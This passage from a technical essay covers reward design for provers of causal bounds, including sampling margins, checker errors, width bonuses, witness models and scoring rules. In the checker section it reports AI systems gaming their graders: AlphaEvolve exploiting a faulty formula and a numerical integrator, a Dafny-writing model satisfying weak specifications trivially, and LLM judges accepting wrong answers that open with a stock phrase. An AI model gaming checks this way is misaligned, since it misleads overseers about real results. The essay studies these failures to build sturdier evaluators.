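So far the recorded shares have been exact, but usually the evaluator has only a sample, and an interval computed from the sample's shares may be invalid for the population. Suppose the school's table came from 1,000 uninvited and 1,000 invited pupils, drawn from a much larger population. If the prover chose the weights before seeing the data, each end of the interval is an average of the pupils' weights, and the textbook formula for the error of an average applies. Moving each end outward by 1.96 standard errors gives 95% confidence in the whole interval and widens [0.4, 0.7] to about [0.37, 0.73].

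But provers usually choose weights after seeing the data. Balke and Pearl's lower bound is the largest of eight expressions, and the largest of several estimates tends to be too high because it is often the one with the largest upward error. If two expressions both equal 0.40 and their estimates have independent standard errors of 0.05, the larger estimate will be about 0.43 on average. A prover rewarded for narrowness can choose among far more than eight sets of weights. One remedy is to have provers choose their weights using part of the data and have the evaluator compute the bound and its margin from the rest, which the provers haven't seen.

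If the evaluator wants to use all the data for both steps, the margin has to allow for the selection. Duarte and colleagues do this by replacing each observed share with a range. In one sample of 1,000, they replaced an observed share of 0.113 with the range 0.073 to 0.163, and the software then searched every population compatible with all the ranges. This method is safe but gives very wide intervals.

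Cooper and colleagues developed a less wasteful method based on subsampling. From a sample of 1,000, their software repeatedly draws 100 observations without replacement and recomputes the bounds. It records how far these stray from the full-sample bounds and scales the differences down, since estimates from 1,000 observations vary less than estimates from 100. The scaled differences determine how far to widen each end. Cooper and colleagues tested this on a simulated population with an instrument, where the sharp bound is [−0.33, 0.56]:

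| | Average width | Part due to sampling error | Samples in which the interval covers the sharp bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact shares | 0.89 | 0 | |
| Ranges for each share | 1.35 | 0.46 | 100% |
| Subsampling | 0.99 | 0.10 | 94.3% |

Across the sample sizes and settings that Cooper and colleagues tried, subsampling cut the part due to sampling error by a factor of 3.8 to 7.1. They also tried the ordinary bootstrap, which draws new samples of the full size with replacement. Its intervals were too narrow and covered the sharp bound much less often than the intended 95%, because the bootstrap is unreliable when small fluctuations change which expression is the largest. They do not claim that subsampling reaches its intended coverage uniformly over all populations, and they warn that it may do worse with 100 observations or fewer.

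The evaluator should prescribe both the assumptions and the method for computing the margin. If provers can choose the method, they can earn a larger bonus just by using the bootstrap.

### Checkers that accepted too much

Even when a method is sound, the formula or program that implements it can contain mistakes, and provers who search hard for a high score tend to find them. One such mistake concerned the third autocorrelation inequality, a problem about functions f that may take negative values. The goal is to find how small the largest absolute value of f's autoconvolution (f convolved with itself) can be, relative to the square of the integral of f. The ratio for any particular f is an upper bound on the smallest possible ratio, so provers look for functions with a low ratio.

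*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) points out that AlphaEvolve's code took the largest value first and the absolute value afterwards. If an autoconvolution has the values 2 and −5, its largest absolute value is 5, but the code would use 2. A search that minimises this faulty formula does not penalise the large negative values that make it wrong. AlphaEvolve seemed to have improved the best known bound from 1.4581 to 1.4557, but the examples behind both numbers score substantially higher with the correct formula. Georgiev and colleagues now treat the two formulas as separate problems, and give 1.4688 as AlphaEvolve's bound for the correct one.

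In another experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and a numerical method estimated the integrals needed for the score. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited the numerical method and got impossibly high scores. Georgiev and colleagues say that they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so a computer can calculate it without sampling.

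Tolerances for rounding errors are another weak point. One of AlphaEvolve's tasks is to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve's checker allows no overlap, but OpenEvolve, an open-source version, allows overlaps of up to one millionth. Wang and colleagues used the looser checker, then shrank every radius by one millionth to remove any benefit from overlaps. Their best packings still beat AlphaEvolve's. An evaluator who needs a tolerance can require provers to convert an approximate answer into an exact one before it counts.

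A prover can also change the statement it is supposed to prove. Tan, who trained a language model to write Dafny programs that meet a given specification, guarded against this by comparing the conditions in each submitted file with the originals. A submission that changed them or switched off verification earned nothing, or lost half a point in a later version. Wang and colleagues similarly keep the evaluation code in a file that the prover's program cannot alter.

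Even an unaltered statement may be too weak. In Tan's first experiment, the average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but some of the successes exploited weak specifications. One task required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned zero. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. When Tan trained on a filtered set of tasks, the reward peaked at 0.247, although the filter had also removed easy tasks. A statement about a bound can have the same flaw. For example, *some* population reproducing the school's table has an effect of at least 0.6. An evaluator who accepted a proof of this as proof of a lower bound would reward [0.6, 0.7], which is narrower than the sharp bound and invalid.

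### What a false acceptance costs

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker by the probability ρ₀ that it accepts a wrong answer and the probability ρ₁ that it rejects a right one. If accepted answers get a reward of 1 and rejected answers get 0, the average reward is ρ₀ for a wrong answer and 1 − ρ₁ for a right one. Right answers therefore get a higher average reward as long as ρ₀ + ρ₁ < 1.

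With a width bonus, this is no longer guaranteed. Let b(w) be the bonus for an accepted interval of width w. A valid interval of width v earns (1 − ρ₁)·b(v) on average, and an invalid one of width w earns ρ₀·b(w). The invalid interval pays better whenever

ρ₀ / (1 − ρ₁) > b(v) / b(w).

Suppose the bonus is 1/w and the checker never rejects a valid interval. The school's sharp bound has width 0.3 and earns about 3.3. An invalid interval of width 0.01 would earn 100 if accepted, so its expected bonus is higher than the sharp bound's if the checker accepts more than 3.3% of invalid intervals. At width 0.001, the threshold falls to 0.33%. Because invalid intervals can be arbitrarily narrow, any error rate above zero gives some invalid interval a higher expected bonus than the sharp bound. A bonus with a maximum tolerates a much higher error rate. If the bonus is 1 − w/2, the sharp bound earns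 0.85 and no interval can earn more than 1, so an invalid interval has a higher expected bonus only if the checker accepts more than 85% of invalid intervals.

The submissions that earn the largest rewards can be invalid even when nobody cheats. Suppose provers submit 900 valid intervals of width 0.6 and, by honest mistake, 100 invalid ones of width 0.01. If the checker accepts all the valid intervals and 2% of the invalid ones, two of the 902 accepted intervals (0.2%) are invalid. But under the 1/w bonus, those two earn 200 of the 1,700 units awarded (12%). They would do more damage under a record rule, because no valid interval could ever beat them.

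More generally, if a share i of the submissions at some width is invalid, the invalid share among the accepted ones is

ρ₀·i / (ρ₀·i + (1 − ρ₁)(1 − i)).

If the checker accepts 2% of invalid bounds (ρ₀ = 2%) and rejects no valid ones (ρ₁ = 0), then 0.2% of accepted submissions are invalid when a tenth of all submissions are, and 15% when nine tenths are. Every submission narrower than the sharp bound is invalid, so at those widths every accepted submission is invalid too, however good the checker is. The evaluator usually doesn't know the sharp bound's width, so can't tell at what width this starts.

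Cai and colleagues correct for a checker's errors by subtracting ρ₀ from the reward and dividing the result by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. If this is applied to a width bonus with ρ₀ = 2% and ρ₁ = 0, an accepted interval receives the full bonus and a rejected one loses about 2% of the bonus it claimed. An invalid interval then earns nothing on average. But the correction assumes that the error rate is the same for all answers, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. They cite findings that language models acting as judges had false-acceptance rates of 35% to 66.8% when answers opened with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. A prover who finds a flaw like that, or like the misplaced absolute value, can collect the bonus every time.

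The evaluator should therefore check the narrowest submissions most carefully, using a second checker that someone else wrote from the mathematical statement. Running AlphaEvolve's formula again would have given the same wrong number, but comparing the code with the inequality exposed the error.

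## Looking for proof that a bound is sharp

A certificate shows that no population compatible with the data and assumptions has an effect outside the interval. To show that the interval can't be narrowed, a prover needs a compatible population whose effect equals the lower endpoint and another whose effect equals the upper endpoint. The evaluator can check each population by addition.

### A population for each end

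These two witness models settle the question for the school:

| Share of pupils | Response to the invitation | Response to the course, first model | Response to the course, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Compliers | Helped | Helped |
| 30% | Defiers | Pass either way | Pass either way |
| 30% | Always-takers | Pass either way | Helped |
| | **Average effect** | **0.4** | **0.7** |

Without an invitation, the compliers skip the course and fail (40%), and everyone else takes it and passes (60%). With an invitation, the defiers skip it and pass (30%), and everyone else takes it and passes (70%). Both models therefore reproduce the school's table. The first has an effect of 0.4, so no valid lower bound can exceed 0.4, and the second has an effect of 0.7, so no valid upper bound can be below 0.7. Together with the certificates for the two ends, this proves that [0.4, 0.7] is sharp.

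The evaluator has to check that a proposed population satisfies the assumptions as well as matching the data. The population used earlier to explain the natural bounds also reproduces the table, and its effect is 0.1, so a prover could offer it as proof that [0.1, 0.7] is sharp. But the invited and uninvited pupils in that population have different mixes of types, which the lottery rules out, so the evaluator should reject it.

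Witness models can be short even when the problem is huge. In a linear problem, some population at each end of the sharp bound uses no more types than there are independent equations in the data. The earlier example with twenty districts and ten grades has about 105 million types but at most 381 independent equations, so a prover can submit a list of 381 types or fewer, and the evaluator only has to add up their shares in 400 cells. The prover may need a long search to find the right list, but the evaluator doesn't have to repeat it.

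### How loose the bound could still be

Usually the witness models found so far don't reach the ends of the submitted interval. The sharp bound then lies somewhere between two known intervals. It contains the inner interval, which runs from the lowest to the highest effect of any witness model, and the verified outer bound contains it. Duarte and colleagues use this to limit how loose the outer bound can be, as a fraction of the sharp bound's width:

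looseness ≤ (outer width / inner width) − 1.

The sharp bound is at least as wide as the inner interval, so dividing by the inner width never understates the looseness. For the natural bounds [0.1, 0.7] and the two witness models above, the formula gives 0.6/0.3 − 1 = 1. This means the natural bounds are at most 100% wider than the sharp bound, and in this case they are exactly 100% wider.

Suppose the provers have found only two less extreme populations. In one, the course helps a third of the always-takers and the effect is 0.5; in the other, it helps two thirds of them and the effect is 0.6.

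| Submitted bound | Effects of the witness models | Formula gives | True looseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0.7] | 0.4 and 0.7 | 100% | 100% |
| [0.1, 0.7] | 0.5 and 0.6 | 500% | 100% |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.4 and 0.7 | 0% | 0% |
| [0.4, 0.7] | 0.5 and 0.6 | 200% | 0% |

The sharp bound gets a worse figure with the poor witnesses than the natural bounds get with the good ones. A large figure can mean either that the bound is loose or that nobody has looked hard enough for extreme populations, so an evaluator who cut a prover's reward because of it might be penalizing a sharp bound. A small figure does show that the bound is close to sharp, because it limits how loose the bound can be, whatever the witnesses are.

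The formula divides by zero when the inner interval has no width. This happens at the second school described earlier, where the effect is exactly 0.55 and so every witness model has that effect. The evaluator can instead use the difference between the widths, which is 0.45 for that school's natural bounds of [0.10, 0.55]. Looking at each end separately also helps. For [0.1, 0.7], the good witnesses prove that the upper end is sharp and that the lower end can rise by at most 0.3.

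Provers can search for witnesses with methods that would be unsafe for computing bounds. An optimiser that stops too early can return an interval that is too narrow, but any population it has found is still a witness if it fits. Duarte and colleagues' software therefore uses ordinary optimisers to extend the inner interval while branch-and-bound narrows the outer one.

However, a model must fit the data exactly to count as a witness. Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, train neural networks to imitate the data while a small penalty pushes the effect up or down. On one data set, the sharp bound was [−0.427, 0.361], but the trained networks had effects of about −0.450 and 0.388, outside the bound, because they matched the data only approximately. An evaluator who accepted these networks as witnesses would have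 an inner interval wider than the sharp bound, and would wrongly conclude that the sharp bound was invalid.

Zhu and colleagues get closer to the true bounds by training with several penalties and extrapolating to a penalty of zero, which gives [−0.430, 0.363]. Both endpoints are still slightly too far out, and the extrapolation doesn't produce a population to go with them. A prover can use these endpoints to decide where to search, but must submit a population whose shares reproduce the data exactly.

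### Why a proof may never arrive

When a problem involves products of unknowns, even the best software may not find the sharp bounds. Zhu and colleagues ran Duarte and colleagues' program on four kinds of problem and compared the results with sharp bounds obtained in other ways. The program found the sharp bounds in two simple instrument problems. It did not converge when the treatment affected the outcome through an intermediate variable. Its intervals there were valid but about 0.31 too wide on average, with the upper end off by 0.136 and the lower end by 0.171.

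These problems are NP-hard in general. An efficient method for all of them would also efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows whether such a method exists.

Linear problems can also become too large to solve. If all variables have two values, an outcome with two direct causes can respond to them in 16 ways, and an outcome with five in about 4.3 billion. Shridharan and Iyengar (2023), in *Scalable Computation of Causal Bounds*, shrink such problems by merging types that produce the same data. At the school, an always-taker who passes leaves the same record whether or not the course helped. The method merges these two types into one and sets its effect to 0 when computing the lower end of the bound and to 1 when computing the upper end. Merging all such pairs reduces the school's 16 types to 12 and leaves the bound unchanged. For problems that are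 still too large, Shridharan and Iyengar offer a faster approximate method, but an approximate answer doesn't prove that a bound is sharp.

In some problems no population attains the end of the sharp bound. Suppose the school also assumes that the course helps at least some always-takers. The effect is then always above 0.4, but it can be as close to 0.4 as we like, so no valid lower bound can exceed 0.4. *Identification and Bounding of Central Moments of Causal Effects* (2026) points out that proving an end unattainable therefore does not prove the bound loose. The evaluator can allow for this by accepting a witness within a stated distance of the end, such as 0.001. A prover can also submit a recipe for populations that come arbitrarily close. Here the recipe is to let the course help always-takers who make up a share s of the school's pupils. The effect is then 0.4 + s, for any s above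 0 and up to 0.3.

The evaluator's rules for certificates can also make a gap permanent. If they allow only arguments about the two pass rates, nobody can certify a lower end above 0.1 or find a witness below 0.4. Limits on certificate length have the same effect. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, four equal pieces with constant bounds certify only that the maximum is at most 0.375, while the true maximum is 0.25. Duarte and colleagues mention a similar compromise for problems with many separate hidden causes. Their software can replace these with one that affects all the variables involved, which makes the problem easier but allows populations that the original assumptions exclude. The bound stays valid but may be loose, and a witness for the simplified problem may not be one for the original.

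Finally, nobody can check a witness against an assumption that is stated only in words. Suppose the list includes the assumption that the course makes "little difference" to always-takers. If "little difference" means that the course raises their pass rate by at most 10 percentage points, the sharp bound is [0.4, 0.43]. If it means at most 50 points, the sharp bound is [0.4, 0.55]. A population with an effect of 50 points is a witness under the second reading but not the first, so the evaluator has to choose a number before anyone can prove sharpness.

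### Conditions that researchers leave out

Many published bounds come from a list of conditions that every compatible population must meet. If the list omits a condition that matters, the bound is valid but loose. The school's natural bounds are an example.

Each pupil's record rules out some of the four responses to the course. A pupil who skips it and fails, for instance, either fails either way or is one whom the course would help. For any group of responses, the share of pupils who have one of them must be at least the share whose records rule out all the others. Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2012), in *Partial identification using random set theory*, build on a theorem by Zvi Artstein, which implies that these conditions are sufficient when we impose them for every possible group. At the school, the conditions for pairs of responses are:

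- From the uninvited: at least 40% fail either way or are helped, and at least 60% are helped or pass either way.
- From the invited: at least 70% are helped or pass either way, and at least 30% are hurt or pass either way.

These conditions alone give [0.1, 0.7]. Conditions on groups of three responses tighten this interval. Every uninvited pupil's record rules out being hurt, so the other three responses must account for the whole school and nobody is hurt. In the same way, the invited pupils' records rule out anyone failing either way. These two extra conditions raise the lower end for the share of pupils the course helps from 0.1 to 0.4.

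Checking every group of outcomes quickly becomes impractical. If four firms each decide whether to enter a market, there are 16 possible outcomes and 65,536 groups of them. Luo, Ponomarev and Wang (2025) write in *Selecting Inequalities for Sharp Identification in Models with Set-Valued Predictions* that researchers commonly select a few conditions by intuition or experience, which gives only an outer set, or outer region in Molinari's terms. Luo and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the smallest list of conditions that still gives the sharp answer. In some models, even that list grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

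A long list of conditions can still be incomplete. Boushehrian and colleagues compare lists of conditions for testing whether data contradict the instrument assumptions. When the instrument and treatment each take two values and the outcome takes three, an earlier formula gives 600 conditions, and the researchers who derived it noted that these might not be enough. Boushehrian and colleagues prove that 12 conditions are enough.

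### Claims of sharpness that needed correcting

A bound described as sharp may be sharp only under extra conditions. In the abstract of *Threshold Crossing Models and Bounds on Treatment Effects*, Shaikh and Vytlacil (2005) report sharp bounds on the average effect of a binary treatment on a binary outcome. In the abstract of the later journal article, *Partial Identification in Triangular Systems of Equations With Binary Dependent Variables*, Shaikh and Vytlacil (2011) say that the bounds are sharp under further conditions, including one about which combinations of characteristics occur. Mourifié (2013), in *Sharp Bounds on Treatment Effects in a Binary Triangular System*, argues that this condition fails in many applications and shows how to tighten the bounds when it does.

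In this model, each person has a hidden reluctance to take the treatment and a hidden tendency towards a bad outcome. People take the treatment if their reluctance is below one threshold, and do well if their tendency is below another. The thresholds depend on observed characteristics, but the hidden traits have the same distribution in every group. Suppose half of group A takes the treatment, and we want to know what share of the group both takes it and would do well without it. In group B, 60% take the treatment, and 20% take it and do well. Suppose we also know that group B does at least as well with the treatment as group A does without it. Then anyone in the unknown share of A has hidden traits that would put a member of B among the 20%, so the unknown share is at most 20%.

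Shaikh and Vytlacil's method compares only groups with exactly equal treatment rates, so it would leave the limit at 50%. Their bounds are sharp when every group has the same range of possible treatment rates. In Mourifié's example, US colleges automatically award financial aid to the students with the best grades and refuse it to those with the worst, so these groups' treatment rates never match anyone else's.

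Other disagreements arise because "sharp" can mean either that each limit is reached in some population or that a single population reaches all the limits at once. Suppose that a test has grades 0, 1 and 2, and that each grade would go to a third of pupils if they all took a course and to a third if none did. The course can help at most two thirds of pupils, which happens if it moves those with grade 0 to 1, those with grade 1 to 2 and those with grade 2 to 0. It can help at most one third by two grades, which happens if it moves those with grade 0 to 2. Each limit is sharp on its own, but no population reaches both. If every pupil with grade 0 moves to 2, only grades 0 and 1 are left for the other pupils, so none of them can improve.

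*Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) calls a bound on a whole distribution pointwise sharp if nobody can tighten it at any single point, and uniformly sharp if one population attains it at every point. The standard bounds on the distribution of treatment effects, called Makarov bounds, are only pointwise sharp. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) therefore says that the known bounds are not fully sharp, and describes the full set of possible distributions as an open problem. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) cites later work that found uniformly sharp bounds, but considers the pointwise ones sufficient for many applications. The difference matters when someone combines the limits. In the example, adding them gives a maximum total gain among pupils who improve of one grade per pupil in the school, but the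 true maximum is two thirds of a grade. An evaluator who asks about a whole distribution should require a single witness model that attains all the stated limits.

Bounds can also be loose because a proof used only some of the available comparisons. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) finds this in a 2018 method by Kim and colleagues for treatments given in different doses. For example, suppose that people who took doses 0, 1 and 2 had average outcomes of 5, 3 and 5. Suppose also that one more unit of the dose changes any group's average by at most 1, and that groups that took neighbouring doses differ by at most 1 when given the same dose. Using only the outcomes of the dose-0 and dose-2 groups, the dose-0 group's average at dose 2 would be between 3 and 7. Using the dose-1 group's outcome as well narrows the range to between 3 and 5.

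Starting from that group's own average of 5 and allowing for two changes of dose gives an upper bound of 7. So does starting from the dose-2 group's average of 5 and allowing for two changes of group. The 2018 method uses only these two starting points. But starting from the dose-1 group's average of 3 and allowing for one change of each kind gives an upper bound of 5. Zhang proves that using every such starting point gives the sharp bound.

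Sharpness in small cases is weak evidence of sharpness in general. Shu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Identification of Probabilities of Causation*, derived formulas for bounds on quantities such as the probability that a person would recover with a treatment but not without it. They proved that the formulas were valid for any number of treatments and outcomes, checked sharpness by linear programming in small cases, and conjectured that it held in the rest. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proved this conjecture, but Boushehrian and colleagues disproved a similar one about short formulas for instruments. With a two-valued instrument, a sharp formula for one end of the range needs 8 expressions when the outcome has two values, 52 when it has three and 325,636 when it has nine, so a short formula can be sharp in the smallest case but not in larger ones. When a prover has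 checked only small cases, the evaluator should credit sharpness only for those cases.

### Paying for witness models

The evaluator should pay for witness models separately from bounds. The first witness deserves a flat fee because it proves that the assumptions are compatible with the data. The evaluator can then pay for each percentage point by which a new witness extends the inner interval. If the first witness at the school has an effect of 0.5, one at 0.4 earns payment for 10 points and one at 0.7 earns payment for 20. Submitting several witnesses between 0.5 and 0.4 earns no more in total than going straight to 0.4, so provers gain nothing by submitting many minor variations.

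The total cost has a known limit, because the inner interval can never be wider than a valid bound. If the evaluator has verified [0.1, 0.7], payments for extensions cannot exceed 60 points, and at the school they stop at 30.

These payments also remove the incentive to assume more than the evaluator permits, because extra assumptions only reduce the number of populations that a prover may submit as witnesses. A population that satisfies a longer list of assumptions also satisfies a shorter one, so it can count in both contests, while a certificate carries over only from the shorter list to the longer. Someone seeking witnesses is tempted instead to submit a population that breaks an assumption, such as the one with an effect of 0.1, but the evaluator can detect that by checking the population against each assumption.

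Extreme witnesses also help catch errors in the validity check. Suppose a faulty checker accepts the invalid interval [0.6, 0.7]. A witness at 0.65 would not reveal the mistake, but one at 0.4 would. Witnesses can also settle some challenges to an accepted bound, because a population at the disputed end proves that that end cannot be tightened.

A prover who submits [0.4, 0.7] can earn a further payment by supplying two compatible populations, one with an effect of 0.4 and one with an effect of 0.7. No compatible population has an effect of 0.1, so a prover who submits [0.1, 0.7] can't supply one for the lower end. Failing to supply a population doesn't prove that the bound is loose, though, because the prover may have found a sharp bound without finding the population that attains it.

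## Setting a width bonus when the best possible width is unknown

An evaluator can give the largest reward to the sharp bound, the narrowest valid interval, without knowing what it is. Suppose a submission that fails the validity check earns nothing, and an accepted interval of width w earns R(w), which is never negative and strictly decreases as w grows. Suppose also that the prover can certify every valid bound and loses nothing by taking more time. Then the sharp bound earns more than any other accepted interval and at least as much as any rejected one.

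To prove this, let [L, U] be the sharp bound and [a, b] any interval that the evaluator accepts. Since [a, b] is valid, it contains the whole identified set, so a is at most L and b is at least U. Its width is therefore at least U − L, with equality only if a = L and b = U. Because R falls with width, R(b − a) is less than R(U − L) unless [a, b] is the sharp bound. The evaluator only has to compute R(b − a), which requires just the submitted endpoints.

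The result needs all of its conditions, including some that are easy to overlook:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The check accepts only valid intervals | The invalid interval [0.6, 0.7] earns more than the sharp bound |
| The question and the assumptions stay fixed | The prover assumes an exact effect and earns the bonus for width zero |
| The bonus always falls with width | If all widths up to 0.6 earn the same, the prover has no reason to improve on [0.1, 0.7] |
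| The prover can certify every valid bound | If certificates may use only the two pass rates, the prover can't do better than [0.1, 0.7] |
| The prover's time costs nothing | The prover stops when another hour costs more than it would earn |
| Only the final interval counts | If every improvement earns a fixed prize, the prover gains by releasing a narrow bound in small steps |

Sometimes, as in the earlier branch-and-bound example, the prover can certify intervals arbitrarily close to the sharp bound but never the sharp bound itself. No submission is then best, because another split always earns slightly more.

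### Scores that use the true value

Forecasters have long had another way to reward narrow intervals, which is to wait for the outcome instead of checking a proof. The most common rule is the interval score that Winkler proposed in 1972. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, report that several large forecasting competitions have used versions of it. A forecaster gives an interval [a, b] that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, and receives a penalty:

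penalty = (b − a) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval).

The distance is zero if y lies inside the interval. For example, suppose the school wants an 80% interval for next year's pass rate, so α = 0.2 and 2/α = 10. A forecaster answers [0.60, 0.80]. If the pass rate is 0.75, the penalty is the width, 0.20. If it is 0.85, the penalty is 0.20 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.70.

Raising the upper end slightly adds the same amount to the width, but saves ten times that amount if the outcome lies above the interval. The forecaster should therefore raise it until the chance of an outcome above it falls to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower end, so the best report runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the forecaster's beliefs. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that this is essentially the only score for such percentiles that treats both sides alike and stays the same when a constant is added to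 all the numbers. They also show that, for many realistic kinds of belief, no score can make the best report the *shortest* interval that has an 80% chance of containing the outcome.

Percentiles of a belief differ from the ends of an identified set. Suppose someone could later reveal the true average effect of the school's course. A prover knows that it lies in [0.4, 0.7] and considers every value in that range equally likely. With α = 0.2, the prover's best report is [0.43, 0.67], which has an expected penalty of 0.27, compared with 0.30 for the sharp bound. Another prover, who is convinced that none of the undetermined pupils would pass without the course, would report the single value 0.7. Both provers know the same proof, and their reports differ only because they guess differently about those pupils.

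A larger penalty for misses favors wider intervals. Fissler, Frongillo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* that if a miss carries an infinite penalty, and a second penalty grows as either end of the interval moves outward, the best report is the full range of possible outcomes. They also note that this result fails if expected scores must be finite.

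Suppose a forecaster is certain that the outcome will be 0.5. For the exact range of possible outcomes to be the best report, the single number 0.5 must have a lower expected penalty than [0.5, 0.9], by some definite amount. Now add a one-in-a-billion chance that the outcome will be 0.9. The full range is now [0.5, 0.9], so that interval must now have the lower expected penalty, however small the added chance. But a tiny chance can change a finite expected penalty only by a tiny amount, so no rule with finite penalties can meet both requirements. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) reaches a similar negative result for a wider class of properties that depend on extremes.

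A validity check makes infinite penalties unnecessary, because an interval that leaves out a possible value fails the check every time, not only on the rare occasions when that value occurs.

The check also removes the need to decide how much extra risk of being wrong to accept for a narrower bound. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, finds no accepted way to make that tradeoff for confidence intervals, which statisticians compute from samples. A common rule scores an interval by adding 1 if it contains the truth and subtracting a fixed penalty per unit of length. Owen recounts a paradox due to James Berger, in which a statistician scores better under this rule by shrinking the interval to a single point whenever the data are very noisy. If the penalty is 0.5 per unit, an interval of length 3 loses 1.5, which is more than the 1 it can gain, while a single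 point loses nothing. The rule thus rewards extreme precision when the data least support it. Limiting the total penalty for length removes the paradox.

A width bonus can create the same problem. If wide accepted intervals scored less than rejected ones, a prover with only a wide bound would do better by submitting an invalid one. The evaluator can prevent this by never giving a valid interval a negative reward.

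Owen also describes a study by L'Ecuyer and colleagues (2023) that set a minimum coverage rate instead of trading coverage off against width. In each of 2,400 simulated tasks, a method for computing 95% intervals failed if fewer than 927 of its 1,000 intervals contained the true value, however short they were. One popular method failed in 1,698 of the tasks. L'Ecuyer and colleagues could apply this test because they knew the true values in their simulations.

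At the school, nobody will ever see the true value. Populations with effects of 0.4 and 0.7 produce the same table, so any score computed from the records is the same for both and can't reward an interval for containing the true value.

Simulated schools with known effects don't solve this problem. A prover scored on them does best by learning which effects the simulation tends to produce. If the undetermined pupils in most simulated schools would pass without the course, the prover would report an interval close to 0.4, although the data allow any effect up to 0.7.

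### Forecasters who believe a range

A forecaster may be unsure of the probability itself and think, for example, that the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 50% and 70%. This range resembles an identified set, because the forecaster considers no value in it more likely than another. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) examine whether a score can encourage forecasters to report such ranges honestly. They require the honest range to earn at least as much on average as any other report, whichever probability in the range is correct. They prove that only a score that is the same for every report meets this requirement, so no score can make honesty strictly better.

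If one forecaster is sure that the chance of rain is exactly 60%, and another believes only that it is between 50% and 70%, the reward must make honesty worthwhile for both. For the first, "60%" must earn at least as much as "50% to 70%" when the chance is 60%. For the second, "50% to 70%" must earn at least as much as "60%" under every chance in the range, including 60%. The two reports must therefore earn the same when the chance is 60%. The same argument applies to the range from 0% to 100%, so a forecaster who knows the exact chance gains nothing by reporting it instead of that vacuous range.

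Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. This person announces in advance how likely they are to use each weighting of the range's two ends, then draws one at random after receiving the range. If the range is 50% to 70%, for example, a weight of one quarter on the lower end gives 65%. They then choose the best action for that probability and pay the forecaster a share of the benefit. The forecaster doesn't know which weighting will be drawn, so misreporting either end risks a worse decision and a smaller payment.

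This works if the forecaster judges the possible payments by the same weightings, and if each probability calls for a different action. It also requires a benefit that depends on the observed outcome. An evaluator at the school could not calculate that benefit, because it depends on how the undetermined pupils would have done without the course.

### The cost of the prover's time

Even when the right answer earns the most, the difference may be too small to pay for the work of finding it. Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, pay a prover to count how many ways there are to make a logical formula true. The verifier can't check the count, but can pick one assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables at random and see whether it makes the formula true. The payment depends on this test and on the reported share of successful assignments. If the true share is p and the prover reports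 q, the average payment is

2 − 2p + 2p² − 2(q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when q = p, so a prover for whom computing takes no effort reports the correct count. If p is 0.4, the correct answer earns 1.52 on average, but answering "half" without looking at the formula earns 1.50.

*Efficient Rational Proofs for Space Bounded Computations* (Campanelli and Gennaro, 2017) shows that a prover with limited time may earn more from many quick wrong answers than from one right answer. If the correct count takes an hour and pays 1.52, while a guess takes a minute and pays about 1.5, sixty guesses earn about 90 in the same hour. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) warns that provers may not care about a difference of a fraction of a cent, and presents payments that guarantee a minimum loss for misleading the verifier.

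A validity check stops provers from earning anything by guessing, but they can still submit wide intervals that take no work. Vacuous answers like [−1, 1] should earn nothing, because under a bonus of 1/w each one earns 0.5, and giving them for seven questions earns 3.5, more than the 3.33 earned by the school's sharp bound.

The bonus also has to be large enough to pay for the search. Suppose the prover starts with looseness l₀ and reduces it at a rate of k per hour, so that after t hours it is l₀e^(−kt). The bonus pays b for each unit of width removed, and an hour of work costs c. The prover's profit is

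b(l₀ − l₀e^(−kt)) − ct.

When the remaining looseness is l, further work removes width at a rate of kl per hour and earns bkl per hour. It is profitable as long as bkl is greater than c, so the prover stops when

l = c/(bk).

With b = 100, k = 0.5 and c = 1, the prover stops at a looseness of 1/(100 × 0.5) = 0.02. There, the interval is shrinking by 0.01 per hour, so the bonus earned per hour equals the hourly cost of working. If the prover starts with the school's natural bounds, with a looseness of 0.3, reaching that point takes about 5.4 hours and gives an interval of width 0.32. A prover who starts with a looseness below 0.02 doesn't work at all.

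Doubling b to 200 halves the final looseness to 0.01. This holds whether the sharp bound is a single number or almost vacuous, because work can't change the sharp bound's width, so that width doesn't appear in the formula. The evaluator therefore knows how changing the bonus affects looseness, even without knowing k, c or the sharp width. But at the school, the payment rises from 28 to 58, so the evaluator pays another 30 to remove only 0.01 of width.

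The formula assumes steady progress, but real provers may need a single new idea. Suppose each hour of search has a 1% chance of finding an argument that raises the school's lower end from 0.1 to 0.4. An hour is then worth 0.01 × 0.3 × b on average, which is 0.3 when b is 100. Since an hour costs 1, the prover never starts. Doubling b to 200 is still not enough, but if b is above about 333, it is worthwhile for the prover to search until it finds the argument.

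If the total payment has a limit, the evaluator can offer a higher rate by paying only for widths that are still in doubt. Suppose the limit is 100, with k and c as before:

| What the evaluator knows before the contest | Widths still possible | Highest rate b | Looseness at which the prover stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 2 | 50 | 0.04 |
| [0.1, 0.7] is valid | 0 to 0.6 | 167 | 0.012 |
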